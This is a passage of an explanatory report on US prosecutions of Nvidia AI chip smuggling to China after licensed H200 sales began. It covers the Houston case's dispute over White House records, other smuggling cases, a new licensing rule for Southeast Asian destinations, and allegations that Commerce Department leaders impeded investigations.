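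Beijing then loosened its block slightly. By late August, ByteDance and Tencent had received some H200s, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* says most had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

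Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales came in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said "national security dynamics" were changing the company's market, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported. Nvidia was still not selling licensed H200s to China in early December.

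It is unclear how many chips this amounted to. Hsu agreed to pay Lenovo about $23,000 a chip, and at that price $2.4 billion would buy roughly 100,000. That fits a Reuters report, published by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. But the report also cites two people who said that another 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. At Hsu's price those would be worth about $14 billion, far more than Nvidia reported. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

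### Did legal sales reduce smuggling?

The Wire China suggested in early 2026 that legal H200 sales might reduce smuggling. Almost no legal chips had arrived before the summer, so the sales could hardly have had that effect by then.

By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one person who spoke to Reuters. If legal chips had been replacing smuggled ones in any quantity, the price should have fallen. Growing demand for AI or tougher enforcement could also have raised it, so the increase does not prove that more chips were being smuggled, but it does mean that a successful smuggler could earn more.

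Legal sales may have created a new kind of diversion. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of H200s had been shipped through intermediaries and indirect routes while Beijing withheld approval for large imports. Someone who smuggles a licensed chip from Hong Kong into the mainland may be evading only China's restrictions, but the transfer also breaks US law if the licence does not cover the buyer.

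Legal H200s also do little for a company that wants a better chip. Sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server, over three times the price of an H200 server, and no licence was available for Blackwell servers.

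## What happened in court and in later enforcement

Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong were due to go on trial in Houston on 15 June 2026, but the trial did not start. Judge Kenneth Hoyt had ordered prosecutors to give the defence unpublished White House material about Trump's relaxed chip policy, and had indicated that he would dismiss the case if they refused. He withdrew the order on 15 June. So far this dispute is the only documented effect of the H200 decision on the prosecution.

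### The fight over White House records

Before a federal criminal trial, prosecutors must give the defence certain evidence, a process called discovery. The Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Brady v. Maryland* requires them to hand over anything the government knows that favours the accused and is "material either to guilt or to punishment", as the New York magistrate judge Aaron (2024) summarised the duty in *United States v. Guan*. Rule 16 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure also requires prosecutors to search their files for evidence that is material to the defence, if the defendant asks. The defendant has to show that the evidence is material, but this is "not a heavy burden", according to a court order that Just Security (2024) published.

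Both duties cover only what "the government" has, which normally means the prosecutors and the agents who worked with them, not every federal office. In Houston, the defence wanted Trump counted as part of the prosecution team. The order that Just Security published came from a case in which Trump, as the defendant, had asked the court to rule on who belonged to the prosecution team.

Lawyers for one of the two men argued that more information about Trump's deliberations with Nvidia and China might prove their client's innocence, Bloomberg Tax reported. They said the White House's records were subject to discovery because Trump controls the Justice Department so tightly. Hoyt went further, writing that the president and the department "together" represent the branch of government that prosecutes, whatever the relationship between them. By that reasoning, any president would be part of the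 prosecution team in any federal case. He told prosecutors to examine "any and all statements published or unpublished" for presidential policies that affected enforcement of the laws at issue, even "tangentially". He did not make clear which records they had to produce.

Prosecutors replied that the communications were privileged. Presidents can keep advice confidential so that their advisers will speak frankly, although a court can override the privilege when a criminal trial needs the evidence. Prosecutors had also argued that the chips had no licence at the time of the alleged scheme, whatever Trump decided later.

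The licensing argument looks strong. The charge against Yuan depends on whether he wilfully conspired to export without a licence, and the alleged scheme was over by the end of May 2025, six months before Trump's post. Private White House conversations that neither defendant knew about could hardly have affected what they thought the law allowed. The records might have helped if they showed that someone secretly authorised such exports in early 2025, but nothing public suggests this.

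The policy change could matter more at sentencing. *Brady* covers evidence about punishment as well as guilt, and federal sentencing guidelines let a judge consider how far an export offence threatened national security. A defence lawyer could reasonably ask how serious the threat was if the government later approved the same chip for Alibaba and Tencent.

Late on 15 June, Hoyt granted the prosecutors' request to reconsider. His ruling was one paragraph at the end of an order delaying the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). He accepted that the department had met its discovery obligations without producing the unpublished White House communications.

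The H200 decision created extra litigation for the prosecution and, briefly, a real risk of losing the case. Hoyt did not find that the alleged exports were lawful or that the new policy gave either man a defence. The dispute may not have caused the delay, since Bloomberg Tax described it as one of several matters the court probably had to resolve before a trial.

### What two former prosecutors thought

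Aaron Zelinsky, a former national security prosecutor now at the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder, told Bloomberg Tax that the government was "sending mixed messages about the importance of these export controls". He was describing a problem for prosecutors at trial, who do not want wider policy concerns complicating what they tell the jury.

Liz Cannon, who used to supervise export-control cases in the section that brought this one, suggested that prosecutors could call a Commerce Department licensing officer to explain that the president's comments had not changed the policy at the time. That should settle the legal point, because the dates are clear. But if the judge allowed it, the defence could cross-examine the officer about the more than 879,000 AI chips that Commerce has since approved for China. A juror might understand that the exports needed a licence in 2025 and still wonder why anyone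 should go to prison over them.

Cannon, now a partner at Hogan Lovells, said Trump had so publicly directed the Justice Department that it was "not entirely a surprise" for a court to count the White House as part of the prosecution team. She thought the defence's point could cause the department trouble even if Hoyt's order did not stand. Defendants elsewhere can still make the same request, and Hoyt's change of mind does not bind other judges.

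### Where the Gatekeeper defendants stand

No new trial date or verdict for Yuan or Gong, who have both pleaded not guilty, had become public by early December 2026.

There is also no public report of a sentence for Hsu, although the court had scheduled his sentencing for 18 February. It was most likely postponed because he promised to cooperate. Judges often wait to sentence a cooperating defendant until he has testified, and the trial at which Hsu might testify has no date. This is an inference from common practice, and he may have been sentenced without any public report. His company, Hao Global, faces probation and a fine of up to twice what it gained from the offence.

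On 1 December, EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) mentioned a decision excluding key evidence in one of five chip-smuggling prosecutions, but did not name the case or give the reason. If it was the Houston case, the ruling could damage the prosecution more than the White House dispute did.

Several alleged participants in the scheme do not face charges. The Wire China found that a vendor in Massachusetts had also sent pallets of Nvidia chips to the New Jersey warehouse, and that the Hong Kong buyer in Hsu's second order appeared to belong to Shengda, a logistics company in Shenzhen. Investigators learned about the warehouse from a tip. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said the informant had acted "out of the goodness of their heart". He supported a bill that would pay people for such reports.

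### Smuggling cases after the decision

The Justice Department has kept bringing smuggling cases since Trump cleared the H200, although some critics expected prosecutors to lose interest in H200 cases or smugglers to be less afraid. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, counted eleven people charged in four cases since November 2025, over roughly $974 million in diverted chips and servers. That total includes the full $160 million from the Houston case, which covers both attempted and completed exports. At the price Hsu agreed to pay Lenovo, $974 million would buy only about 43,000 chips, towards the low end of the Center for a New American Security's estimate of smuggling in 2024 alone.

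The oldest of the four cases is in Tampa, Florida, where prosecutors announced charges a few weeks before the H200 decision. The defendants allegedly used a company called Janford Realtor, which had never completed a property deal, to send 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Agents stopped a later shipment of 50 H200s. The timing of the decision was awkward in Tampa as well as in Houston. FOX 13's *Weeks after Tampa indictments over AI chip smuggling, Trump authorizes exports* describes a reporter asking the US attorney there what the new policy meant for the case.

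The largest case concerns Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. Prosecutors allege that its co-founder Wally Liaw, the former head of its Taiwan office Steven Chang, and a broker, Willy Sun, sold $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, which sent $510 million of them on to China. Those servers held H200 and Blackwell B200 chips. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) called the case the highest-profile crackdown on alleged AI chip smuggling to China. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in the autumn and must testify if prosecutors ask him to. Chang is at large in Taiwan. Super Micro and Nvidia are not defendants.

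According to EconoTimes, prosecutors in the Super Micro case have a recording from 18 December 2025, the day before Commerce Department inspectors were due, in which Sun and others allegedly use a hair dryer to help replace serial-number stickers. Sun then allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. Ten days before the recording, the Justice Department had announced Gatekeeper and Trump had cleared the H200. Neither announcement made the group stop. The alleged sticker swap suggests that they still feared the inspectors as much as ever, although they also had Blackwell chips to hide.

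On 1 October 2026, agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a computer company near Los Angeles, and accused him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. In the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold them to the Chinese government, a stronger claim than prosecutors have made about the buyers in the Houston case. John Eisenberg, the department's national security chief, promised to protect "the American advantage in the chips that power this technology", much as he had when discussing Gatekeeper ten months earlier. The department's press releases show no sign that Trump has muzzled it, as Elizabeth Warren feared he would.

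The H200 decision cannot have encouraged Lui's alleged exports, which took place in 2023 and 2024, according to CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million* (2026). Charges came at least 21 months after the last alleged export. Other cases have moved faster. Agents arrested Yuan six months after he allegedly helped to inspect the chips. Even so, Super Micro is the only one of Dennis's four cases with known allegations that run past 8 December 2025, and that scheme had started earlier. None of the four cases shows that anyone decided to smuggle because of Trump's post.

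On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people, reportedly including Nvidia employees, in a case over newer chips. They alleged that 74 of 130 servers with B300s, another Blackwell chip, had entered China. Dent (2026), in *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China*, took this as a sign that illegal exports were continuing despite the relaxed US rules. They probably were, but Trump had not relaxed the rules for Blackwell chips. The few later cases suggest a slight shift from H200s towards Blackwell chips.

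### The November licensing rule

Hsu told Lenovo that one of his orders was for a company in Thailand, and exports there did not need a licence. In the Lui case, the paperwork named Malaysia or Singapore, and exports to those countries did not need a licence either when the servers left the United States. The Commerce Department announced on 16 November 2026 that advanced-chip exports to Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States.

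This would have made Hsu's Thai story much less useful. A smuggler who names a false customer in Bangkok must now persuade BIS, and not just a computer maker that wants the sale, that the customer exists.

The exception for American companies could be a weakness. Hao Global, in Texas, and Janford Realtor, in Florida, were both American companies on paper. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports the findings of a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned companies based in the United States, some of which had leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia. Those deals were not necessarily illegal, but the rule's effect will depend on whether BIS looks at who owns a buyer or only at its address. Gong's alleged method of exporting chips as "adapters" would defeat the rule altogether, because no one would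 apply for a licence.

### The allegations about Commerce

In early December 2026, insiders accused Lutnick and other Commerce Department leaders of impeding investigations into Nvidia chip smuggling, which raised doubts about the government's commitment to enforcement. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) quotes a source who said smuggling cases had "died inside Commerce". The department's investigators reportedly turned to the FBI instead. Lutnick is due to testify about Nvidia on 17 December.

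If the insiders are right that Commerce Department leaders got in the way of pursuing dishonest buyers, smugglers have more reason to feel safe than Trump's post gave them. The allegation would also weaken the argument that the two announcements of 8 December were consistent, because that argument depends on the department both approving honest buyers and pursuing dishonest ones.

The department had told the public something very different. David Peters, its head of export enforcement, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in February that the United States was stepping up its efforts against chip smuggling, according to Bloomberg. When agents arrested Lui, Peters said BIS was committed to using "all lawful means" to hold violators accountable. BIS has also punished large companies. In February it fined Applied Materials $252 million for shipping $126 million in chipmaking equipment to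 China through a Korean subsidiary, a penalty of twice the value of the goods, Fortune (2026) reported.

None of this rules out the insiders' account, because the department could have finished some cases and blocked others. Peters could also be describing his investigators' work accurately even if officials above him obstructed it. A list of dropped investigations, with dates and reasons, would be better evidence than further statements from either side.

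BIS also has staffing problems unrelated to obstruction. The Wire China reported that employees have been leaving steadily since the start of 2025. It cited a January 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report that the administration had forced out two officials who worked on restraining China's technological progress.

### What more prosecutions can mean

The number of prosecutions depends on how much smuggling occurs, how much of it investigators detect, and how often prosecutors bring charges. Five cases could come from 25 smuggling rings if the government catches one in five, or from 100 if it catches one in twenty. A rise from two cases to five might mean that agents got better at catching smugglers, that there were more smugglers to catch, or both. If Commerce was blocking investigations, the number of cases could fall while smuggling rose.

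There are reasons to suspect both. Peters said in February that enforcement was increasing, and the cases since then are bigger than Gatekeeper. Meanwhile, the price of an H200 server in mainland China tripled in a year, which gave smugglers more to gain. Lennart Heim, the AI policy analyst, was struck that Hsu's ring had operated inside the United States, where police are much more active than in Malaysia or Singapore. He asked, "how many more like them are there?" The number can't be determined from court cases, which cover only the rings that agents found.

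Jensen Huang told senators at a hearing on 3 December that he believed people were still smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but he did not give a number. This was a concession, as Nvidia had called data centres built from smuggled products "a nonstarter". Huang had resigned on 12 November but was back as chief executive by the end of the month. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would create a senior compliance post that reports to him and to the board, according to EconoTimes.

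The new officer may find it hard to detect much of the trade. Lenovo sold Hsu his chips, and prosecutors say the Super Micro servers went to China through a Super Micro customer, so in both cases the goods were diverted after Nvidia had sold them. On-site checks may not catch diversion either. Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's premises in August 2025, but prosecutors allege that the inspectors were looking at dummy servers.
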